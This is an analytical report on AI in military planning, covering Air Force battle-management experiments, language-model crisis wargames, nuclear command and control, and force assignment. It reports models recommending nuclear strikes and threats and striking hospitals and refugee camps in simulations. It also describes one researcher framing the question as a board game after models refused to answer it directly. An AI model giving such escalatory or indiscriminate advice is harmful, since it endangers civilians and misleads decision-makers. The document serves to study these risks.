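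The DASH-1 experiment in April 2025 tested tools that suggest which actions against an object on the map are possible, permitted and desirable. Battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as people's. These figures come from an Air Force official quoted in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) by Deb Henley, who works in the public affairs office of the wing that hosts the experiments. Because the run without the new software came first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

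In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon system for a target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that people made three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per second. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the series, gave a smaller figure for the same event, saying that recommendations came 16 times faster, and one airman put the human baseline at about ten minutes. The speakers may have been timing different parts of the job.

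General Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked, and he described the mistakes as subtle. In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a plan might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud, which can blind the weapon's sensor. He blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in every relevant factor.

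Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, since people also made mistakes. But if software has the same error rate as people and produces far more plans, it also produces far more wrong ones. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. If 70% were valid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones.

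DASH-3, in September 2025, produced the figures that officials quote most. Seven teams built tools to generate complete courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kinds of problem. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the operators took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, while the best software took under a minute and 97% of its plans met that standard. One operator described some of the software's plans as "80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on.

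Ohlund explained the low human score in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the operators under time pressure. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of weapon performance that people often forgot or misremembered. One participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company that scored 97% had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

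That preparation would also take time in a real headquarters, and the "under a minute" figure excludes it. The experiment is good evidence that software can beat inexperienced crews on unfamiliar problems once someone has cleaned the data. It is much weaker evidence about how software would compare with a trained crew doing its usual job. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

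DASH-3 also can't show that developers had solved the cloud problem from DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Organisers instead announced its effects manually, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan can ignore cloud without containing any false statements.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, supplied by different companies, in a larger event called MASH. One tool suggested actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the courses of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the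 data was continuing, and gave no figure for how many plans were viable.

Knowing how often each tool is right matters more when tools are linked, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time.

A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH round in July 2026. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and showed developers performance data after each trial. Changing the rules was a useful addition because a planning tool that works from a fixed list of rules would handle such changes poorly. The release gives no accuracy figures.

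### What the published results leave out

The DASH-3 release doesn't say who judged whether a plan was viable, what standard they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who know can rate a tool too highly because they want it to succeed, or too harshly because they distrust it. At MASH, the operators who used the tools also evaluated them, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is sensible for improving software quickly, but it produces weak evidence of how well the software works.

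The number of trials is missing too. If people produced 25 plans and 12 were viable (48%), a longer experiment could easily give a figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 500 plans, the range would shrink to about 44% to 52%. The gap between 48% and 97% is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences, such as those between companies, could be.

The headline also compares the best of several tools with people's overall score. If each of the seven tools had a true 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 93% on average through luck alone. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. A buyer who will purchase only one tool can reasonably choose the top scorer, but should then test it again on new problems.

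The most important omission from the published results is the share of bad plans that operators caught. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance and workload, so this figure may exist. Without it, the quality of the final decisions is unknown, because the 97% figure describes the software's plans before operators choose among them. Operators who expect the software to be right may check less carefully, and when nearly every plan is good, they get little practice at spotting bad ones.

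### How long checking takes

General Claude expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will still check whether plans are viable. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a plan's weapons, fuel, timing and likely effects. Checking the software's ten plans from DASH-2 would then take 50 minutes, while people took 16 minutes to write three. The human plans need checking too, since half of those in DASH-3 failed, but writing and checking three would still take only 31 minutes. To check all ten of the software's plans in 16 minutes, the officer would have to spend only about 95 seconds on each.

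Longer lists are hopeless for this kind of review. At five minutes each, 6,000 solutions would take 500 hours.

A headquarters can shorten the work by having a program reject plans that break a known limit and by asking people to check fewer plans. In the table, the automated check takes a few seconds and rejects three of the ten plans. By doing the arithmetic, it can also cut the time a person needs from five minutes to two.

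| What people check | Plans | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan, in full | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Plans that pass the automated check, in full | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Plans that pass, for matters of judgement only | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| The top three plans, in full | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| The top three that pass, for matters of judgement only | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The software's real time saving is in the last row. That saving depends on officers trusting the automated check enough not to repeat its work, so someone has to test the check. The saving is also much smaller than the comparison of eight seconds with 16 minutes suggests.

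Cutting a list of ten plans to three does little harm if the plans fail for unrelated reasons. If each plan has a 70% chance of being viable, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the three is viable. But if the software did not account for cloud cover, all ten may fail for that reason. The three highest-ranked plans are also often minor variations on one idea. A staff would do better to ask for three that use different routes, weapons or timings, even if one ranks seventh.

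Automated checks are good at catching errors in form and arithmetic. In the sample plan in COA-GPT's instructions, one unit has a command that isn't on the permitted list, and the entry for an aviation unit contains an order to an infantry unit. A simple program would find both errors. A program can also check that an aircraft carries the weapon the plan assigns to it and has enough fuel to return.

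Rule-based checks miss any factor that nobody has written down as a rule. A rule against using infrared weapons through thick cloud is easy to add once somebody has thought of it, provided the system also receives weather data. If the planning and checking programs share one list of rules, the check won't catch a plan that ignores a factor missing from that list. Having a separate team write the checking rules reduces this risk.

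Wrong data, such as an overstated count of a battery's ammunition, pass the checks just as easily. Plans that are valid individually can still conflict, for example when two need the same tanker at the same hour. Ohlund wants commanders to be able to carry out several attacks at once, so a program must check the plans together.

Rules help least in assessing how the enemy will respond and whether the objective is worth the losses and damage. A simulation can play out the enemy's moves, but only as well as someone has modelled the enemy, and COA-GPT's opponent barely moved. A program can estimate that a plan will lose nine vehicles and leave a hospital without power for two days, but the commander has to decide whether the objective justifies this, and needs enough of the time saved to think it through.

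How long commanders need to check a plan properly depends on their role in making it. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a person "in the loop", who helps to build the options, from one "on the loop", who makes final decisions after the computer has made, sorted and ranked all the recommendations. Someone who helped to build a plan already knows many of its assumptions, while someone who sees only the finished list has to find them during the check. Each proper check therefore takes longer for a person on the loop, although that is the faster arrangement.

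## Using language models as advisers in a crisis

Officers can check a transport plan by counting trucks, fuel and hours, but they have no comparable way to check advice on how a rival government will react to a threat. Researchers have therefore put language models into simulated crises to see what they recommend. Many models escalated, some as far as nuclear weapons, but how often they did so depended heavily on the simulation's rules and the wording of the question.

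### What a leader might ask

A leader or senior staff officer could ask a language model to summarise incoming reports, predict what the adversary will do, or recommend a response. Summarising is the easiest of these. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot what armed forces could do with such models and tried it on a few tasks. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but its suggestions for military uses changed when they repeated the conversation on another day. Most of the paper's list of uses comes from Copilot's own answers, so the list is better evidence of what people might try than of what works.

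A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent Washington two messages in two days. In the first, he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In the second, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy publicly answered the first. A summary that merged both messages into one list of Soviet demands would have been accurate, but anyone who read only the summary could have missed the option of answering the first offer separately.

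Predictions are hard to score even after the crisis has ended. A model might predict an attack, and the leader might move troops in response. If no attack comes, the troops may have deterred it, or the adversary may never have planned one.

Recommendations are harder still, because people who agree on every fact can disagree about how much risk of war a piece of territory is worth. There are also few cases to learn from. Kenneth Payne of King's College London notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that no great-power crisis has led to the use of nuclear weapons, and that luck may explain this as well as restraint.

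### The first experiments

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries, choosing from a fixed list of actions each turn. Most of the models escalated, and some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

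In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne describes the models in that study as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. The study's own wording, as quoted by Touchent (2026) in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, is milder: the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario.

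Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because most later experiments have no human players.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

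In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. Payne counts all of these as nuclear use, but some may have involved only threats, because his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

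All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, in which the game replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. (A few of Payne's footnotes list these as GPT-5.2's own choices, which contradicts his main text.)

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when there was a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne concludes that testers should vary the time limit, since a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another.

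The scenarios in the deadline games were also more alarming. In one, Payne told both models that the enemy was about to launch and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that had taken the more forceful action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in force was larger. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used nuclear weapons. The scoring ignored civilian deaths. The models weren't given the numbers behind these rules, but they could see territory change hands. A model that made a concession to an escalating opponent would have lost territory.

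### Choosing civilian targets

Rivera's method can also measure whether models choose targets that the law of war protects. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulated air wars each. In each simulation, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions per turn.

Llama attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about two thirds of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall used casualty figures from past conflicts to estimate the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian site or on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns of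 the simulated wars to 27.7 in the last five.

Half of the 30 actions on offer were strikes, and five of those were against civilian targets. Drinkall accepts that this list may have encouraged aggression. The models still chose civilian targets far less often than chance would predict. A program that picked all 252 actions at random would make about 42 such strikes per simulation, 12 times as many as Llama. But an officer using such a model to propose targets would still have to catch all three or four strikes on civilian targets in each simulation.

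### Asking the same question again

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues tests how stable a model's advice is. The team comes from CSIS and Scale AI, which has an interest in military use of these models because it is building Thunderforge. The team gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by international relations experts. In 76 of these, the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. The options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of a question five times, with the options in random order.

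All eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers. They recommended nuclear threats in about 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once can't tell whether the next answer would be different. Asking five times takes little effort and would show whether the answers vary, but consistent advice can still be unsound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

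The advice also depended on which country received it. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most eight percentage points.

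The language of the prompt can matter more. Touchent had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Three other models, including two Claude models, showed a similar effect. The other five recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

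Touchent also added a sentence to the English prompt telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, although the prompt was already in English. When the added sentence told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. A staff that had tested its prompt carefully could therefore get quite different advice after a small, untested edit.

### Do escalating models make crises more dangerous?

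It is tempting to conclude from these experiments that language models would make real crises more dangerous. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Models tend to escalate in simulated crises.
2. They would give similar advice in a real crisis.
3. Their advice would be more escalatory than what leaders would hear or decide without them.
4. The advice would change what leaders do.
5. The resulting decisions would make war more likely or more destructive.

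There is good evidence that models escalate in simulations, but not for any fixed rate at which they do so. Three of the experiments included GPT-5.2, with very different results:

| Experiment | What the model was asked to do | Results for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a side that wins at once if it launches | Recommended launch in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a state that gains territory by escalating further than its rival | Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or beyond in 64% of games, but never chose all-out nuclear war |
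| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options for a real state, with no score | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These percentages measure different things, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide, but the rules probably explain much of the difference. Touchent framed the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The prompt didn't mention civilians and stated that the model's leaders expected to win. Launching is the correct move under those rules, so a high launch rate shows that the model played to win.

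Real crises don't have such rules, and a real adviser can suggest actions that aren't on a list. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some escalation questions with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it 19% of the time. Most of the alternatives they proposed, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. In the arms control scenarios, more than half the answers rejected both listed options, and all of these proposed conditional cooperation. A fixed list can therefore make a model look more hostile than it would if it could answer freely. But the list doesn't account for the nuclear threats, because the models could always choose to do nothing or use conventional force.

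Few studies have compared language models with people in the same crisis scenarios. Payne, Touchent, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues did not put human players through the scenarios they gave the models. Comparing the models with history is unfair, because leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 faced the prospect of real deaths. Drinkall cites a hypothesis from the political scientist John Emery that people also escalate more in abstract, computerised wargames, which hide the human consequences. A fair test would have experts and current models play the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did with earlier models.

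None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes a leader's decision. Payne's and Drinkall's models acted as governments, with no person to overrule them. An experienced leader might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or become more careful after reading it. Seeing a nuclear threat on every list of options could also make it seem ordinary, even to leaders who aren't persuaded to make one. Researchers could measure the effect of a model's advice by giving it to half the participants in a wargame and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

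The last premise is also uncertain, since a threat sometimes makes an opponent back down. Threats usually failed in Payne's games, but the opponents were models that never made concessions. Restraint also has risks. In open-ended games, the opposing models learned to predict GPT-5.2's restraint and took its territory. So training a model to always recommend the mildest option would not make it a safe adviser.

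The experiments show that the models' advice is unreliable, which is reason enough not to base a decision about war on it. If a small change in wording can turn a recommendation to wait into one to strike, a leader can learn very little about the crisis from the recommendation. The claim that models would make real crises more dangerous needs more assumptions, and the experiments don't establish it.

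### Warning, communications and planning

Nuclear command and control is the system that detects an attack, informs leaders, and carries their orders to nuclear forces. AI could support several parts of it without deciding whether to launch.

Classifiers could help warning centres distinguish a missile launch from a space rocket, a fire or a faulty sensor. Developers have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train and test such software on data from missile tests and simulations. Communications software could find a working route for a message through a damaged network or detect an intruder, but it would have to let every genuine order through and block every false one. Planning software could match weapons to targets and calculate flight times. Staff have plenty of time to check such plans in peacetime, but not if the software rewrites them during an attack.

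False warnings have happened without AI. In November 1979, a training scenario on a US warning computer looked to operators like a Soviet attack. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused Soviet warning satellites to signal five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing.

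Petrov could compare two sources that disagreed. Software that combined them into one figure, such as a 60% chance of attack, might have been more accurate on average, but it would have hidden the disagreement, which was his most useful information.

Nuclear warning is also an extreme case of the base-rate problem. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives one serious false alarm every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real. Software that cut false alarms to one per century would raise this only to about 1 in 11, and officers would have much less experience of dismissing false alarms. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might rise to 1 in 10 a year. About half the original system's alarms would then be real, though they would look the same on the screen. An officer is therefore most likely to believe a false alarm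 during a crisis, when acting on it would do the most harm.

Leaders have little time to check whether a missile warning is real. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Once officers have assessed the warning and reached the president, only a few minutes may remain. If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have two more minutes to question the warning or wait for a second source. That extra time would be lost if commanders scheduled the decision two minutes earlier.

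Some governments may have a reason to automate more. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that an automated nuclear threat can be more credible because people have less control over it. Having less control also makes it harder for people to stop a false alarm.

### What states have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven that have said so are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

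In the best-known statement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has political value because the two governments agreed on little else about military AI. But it doesn't define human control or give either side a way to check what the other has built.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act doesn't list any forbidden systems. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further in one respect, by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those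 critical to carrying it out. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. A later government can change commitments like these more easily than it can change a law.

The UN General Assembly passed a broad resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 5 states abstaining. States were much more divided over a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and both the United States and Russia voted no. The two largest nuclear powers have both promised not to let a machine decide on a launch, but their votes suggest that they would rather set their own terms than accept the UN's. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states.

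Most of these promises of human control cover the final decision but not how the leader gets the information behind it. Suppose a president has six minutes to decide, and a screen shows a 94% chance that an attack is under way and lists three ways to retaliate. The president will make the decision personally, so the promise is kept. But the software may already have left out the option of waiting and discarded a radar reading that showed nothing.

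Of the commitments described here, only the 2022 wording about "informing" the decision clearly covers this problem, and it doesn't specify how much a person has to check. A more useful promise would require that leaders can see when sensors give conflicting readings, that waiting is always among the options, and that at least one source of warning reaches them without passing through AI. Governments could make this promise without revealing how their warning systems work, although other states would still struggle to verify it.

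## Assigning forces to tasks, over days and over months

Software is far better suited to assigning units to jobs than to advising a leader in a crisis. A staff can list the jobs, the units and the limits, and a program can find the best match and prove that no better one exists. The same mathematics can be used to assign aircraft for tomorrow or brigades for next year. The result still depends on how the staff defines "best" and on reports about which units are fit to go.

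### The assignment problem

Three transport units must carry out three delivery jobs, one each. The table shows how many hours each unit would need for each job.

| Unit | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The best plan gives job 2 to unit A (4 hours), job 1 to B (3 hours) and job 3 to C (5 hours), for a total of 12 hours. A planner who took the quickest match first would give job 1 to A (2 hours) and job 3 to C (5 hours), which would leave B with job 2 (9 hours), for a total of 16 hours. A is the quickest unit at job 1, but it beats B by only one hour there and by five hours at job 2.

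Proving that 12 hours is the minimum doesn't require trying every plan. If each unit could do its own quickest job, the total would be 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 hours. But one unit has to do job 2, which takes A two hours longer than its quickest job, B six hours longer and C three hours longer. Every plan therefore takes at least 10 + 2 = 12 hours.

Let c(i, j) be the hours that unit i needs for job j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the plan gives job j to unit i and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the values of x that minimize the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j) over all units and jobs, while giving each unit one job and each job one unit. If the table holds the value of each match instead of the hours, the program looks for the largest sum. Limits on fuel, crews or equipment become extra conditions, such as a rule that all the trips together use no more fuel than the depot holds.

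Three units and three jobs allow only six plans. Ten of each allow 3.6 million, and with 20 of each, a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 77 years. Programs called solvers avoid checking every plan by using bounds like the one above. They can quickly match thousands of units to thousands of jobs if the only rule is that each unit gets one job. Shared limits make the problem much harder, because sending a tanker to one mission changes what is possible for the others. In that case, a solver splits the plans into groups, works out the lowest total each group could reach, and drops any group that can't beat the best plan so far. If it runs out of time, it can still report that its plan is within, say, 2% of the best possible. That figure assumes the hours in the table are correct, and if they are wrong, the plan may be further from the best.

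The total also counts an hour on every job equally. If job 1 is a delivery of blood to a field hospital, the 16-hour plan gets the blood there in two hours instead of three. Suppose an hour on job 1 counts w times as much as an hour elsewhere. The 16-hour plan then scores 2w + 14 and the 12-hour plan 3w + 9, so the 16-hour plan has the lower total when w is more than five. A commander might well prefer it, but the software will show the 12-hour plan as optimal unless somebody has entered the weight. It is easy to forget to enter a requirement for reserves, too. A solver set to maximize the number of targets hit tomorrow will use every aircraft unless the staff adds a rule that holds some back.

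### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The air tasking cycle turns a commander's guidance into one day's air missions. It nominally takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates back to the Vietnam War and still appears in a 2024 Air Force manual. Because each day needs its own missions, staff work on several cycles at once. A single cycle can involve hundreds of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose the cycle as the second case study in their July 2026 paper, alongside ammunition resupply.

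| Stage | Hours before missions start | What the staff produces | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | A directive setting priorities for the air campaign | Not covered in the case study |
| Target development | 60–36 | One ranked list of targets | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one shared record |
| Weaponeering | 48–18, together with allocation | A suitable weapon and aircraft type for each target | Gather the facts that planners need |
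| Allocation | 48–18, together with weaponeering | A master plan for aircraft, crews and tankers | Draft the plan in minutes |
| Writing the orders | 18–12 | The air tasking order and its supporting documents | Produce nearly all of the text |
| Execution | 0, then for 24 hours | The missions themselves | Existing tools already help |
| Assessment | During and after the missions | Damage reports for the next target list | Maven and similar tools already help |

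In target development, the main problem is keeping copies of the target file consistent. Headquarters often can't share one file because of secrecy rules or poor connections, so each edits its own copy. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list because of new information, another's old copy may still show it as a target. A single shared record would remove that risk, but any mistake in it would reach every headquarters.

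Weaponeering depends most on experienced people. The right weapon depends on the effect the commander wants, since putting a building out of use for a while takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. Squadrons usually promise a set number of flights a day with a general-purpose load, and planners match most targets to those flights. When a target needs something unusual, the operations centre and the squadron have to arrange it through a round of calls. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to do this planning reliably but could make many of the calls unnecessary by showing which weapons, aircraft and crews are available.

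Allocation is the same kind of problem as the transport example, with many more conditions. Each strike may need escorts, jamming aircraft and fuel from a tanker at a particular time. The CSET paper compares allocation to the scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do every day. The mathematics is the same, but an enemy may shoot down the aircraft in a military plan. A planner may therefore prefer a slower plan with a spare tanker to the quickest plan, which fails if one tanker is lost. A solver will find the slower plan only if the staff has set it to allow for losses.

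The last planning stage is tedious. Staff give every aircraft a call sign, radio frequencies, and a time and place to refuel, then enter all of this in rigid formats that other machines read. People read the accompanying special instructions, so a language model might help write them.

Software would probably help most with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions start. According to a first-hand account in the CSET paper, General Tommy Franks lost patience in Iraq in 2003 when he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that were already on file but had suddenly become urgent. Aircraft on alert can take a few such targets, but not dozens. Adding a target to the finished plan means taking aircraft from another mission, finding replacements for them and rearranging the tankers.

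The problem appears even with three units. If a blocked road raises B's time for job 1 from three hours to eight, the old plan takes 17 hours and the new best plan takes 16. Saving that hour requires A and B to swap jobs, perhaps after their crews have loaded and studied the route. A staff can prevent such changes by having the solver add a penalty for each changed order. With a penalty of one hour per order, the two changes raise the new plan's total to 18 hours, so the solver keeps the old plan at 17.

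All the gains in the case study are projections, because the system does not exist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect allocation to take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 study by three Air Force officers, although the 2024 manual describes much the same process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also say software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. The 60-hour total counts 12 hours twice, because target development overlaps with the next stage, so the steps actually span 48 hours.

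The paper doesn't give a length for the new cycle. If allocation took four hours and writing the orders took one hour instead of six, the staff would save 13 to 19 hours, but the cycle would still last 53 to 59 hours unless target development also became faster. The paper predicts that it would, by analogy with XVIII Airborne Corps's use of Maven, but nobody has published a trial that compared the current and new air cycles.

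### Why the data are the main obstacle

As with ammunition resupply, getting the facts about one's own forces is harder than writing the software. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target needs four long-range missiles, and the software finds a squadron with two suitable jets and two available pilots. Only the squadron has records of whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile. The software may send a crew that can't do the job if it doesn't check qualifications, or leave qualified crews on the ground if it rejects everyone with a missing record.

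Squadrons and depots have long treated such records as local paperwork. The records' owners reasonably worry that outsiders will misread the data or find errors in them. The Pentagon identified data sharing as a problem 20 years ago. It has since become much better at sharing intelligence and unit locations, but has made little progress on sharing data about ammunition, trucks, spare parts and pilots' qualifications. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to catalogue their data and open access to them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also list several newer Air Force planning tools, but only one, KRADOS, appears to work with live data in real operations centres.

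### Rotating units over months

Force management is the same matching problem over a longer period. Combatant commands ask the Pentagon for units beyond those they already have. The Joint Staff compares the requests with what the services can supply, and the defence secretary decides which units go. Units can't stay away indefinitely, because people need rest, equipment needs repair and crews need training. The planner must therefore choose which units to send in each period, subject to a rule about how long each unit must then spend at home.

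For most of the 2010s, the US Army's policy was to deploy units for up to one year and then keep them at home for at least two, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021). If units spend r periods at home for each period deployed, a force of N units can keep N ÷ (1 + r) deployed. With two periods at home for each one deployed, the Army's 45 active brigades sustained 45 ÷ 3 = 15 overseas in the late 2000s.

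The Pentagon used to compare the whole force with the deployed part, so this same pattern appears in old records as 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A program that read an old "3 to 1" in the modern sense would plan for 30 ÷ 4, or seven and a half units, instead of ten.

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's goal was a 3 to 1 ratio, with troops spending three years at home for each year away. *1:3 deployment-to-dwell goal is going to depend on demand from combatant commands* (Defense News, 2021) explains that the Army was then starting a cycle of eight months each for modernisation, training and missions. A unit might not deploy during its mission phase, which would give it longer at home, but that depended on how many forces the combatant commands requested.

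During the Iraq war, the Army fell short of its goal of keeping at least two units at home for each one deployed. CBO estimated that sending extra forces would cut the ratio from about 1.2 to about 0.9. In a force of 30 units, that would mean raising the number deployed from about 14 to 16, when the goal allows only ten. This is possible for a while, but units perform worse the longer they are away, and more of their people leave the military. For a short war, a government can send far more than the sustainable number, as the United States did in 1991. A solver that treats the goal as an absolute limit would wrongly show only ten units available in an emergency.

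Readiness is a unit's ability to do its assigned job, judged from its people, equipment, supplies and training. If a fifth of the 30 units won't be ready when their turn comes, only 24 can be deployed in rotation, and they sustain eight deployed units instead of ten. A low rating is expected just after a unit returns, so it doesn't by itself put the unit in that fifth. The Army system that Dabkowski (2009) analysed had a separate pool, called Reset, for units that were reorganising.

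A planner can hide the shortage for a time. Suppose the 30 units take turns in three groups of ten, and two units in each group aren't ready. The first group is two short, so the planner borrows two units from the second and sends them out a period early. The second group is now four short. If the planner borrows four from the third group, the third will be six short. The commands receive ten units in each of the first two periods, so anyone who looks only at deployments will think the rotation is working.

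The Army has had this problem with people as well as units. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, it often kept National Guard combat brigades at 80% to 90% of their required strength. When many of these brigades began deploying to Iraq in 2005, the Army filled the gaps with soldiers from other brigades, leaving those even shorter of soldiers when they deployed.

### How US systems use readiness data

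In 1999, Congress told the Pentagon to build a readiness system with timely, objective and accurate data, according to *Military Readiness* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The resulting Defense Readiness Reporting System is the source for the Pentagon's required readiness reports, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Defense Primer*. The Center for Public Integrity reported that 6,000 Army units and 350 Marine Corps units filed data every month, but did so inconsistently.

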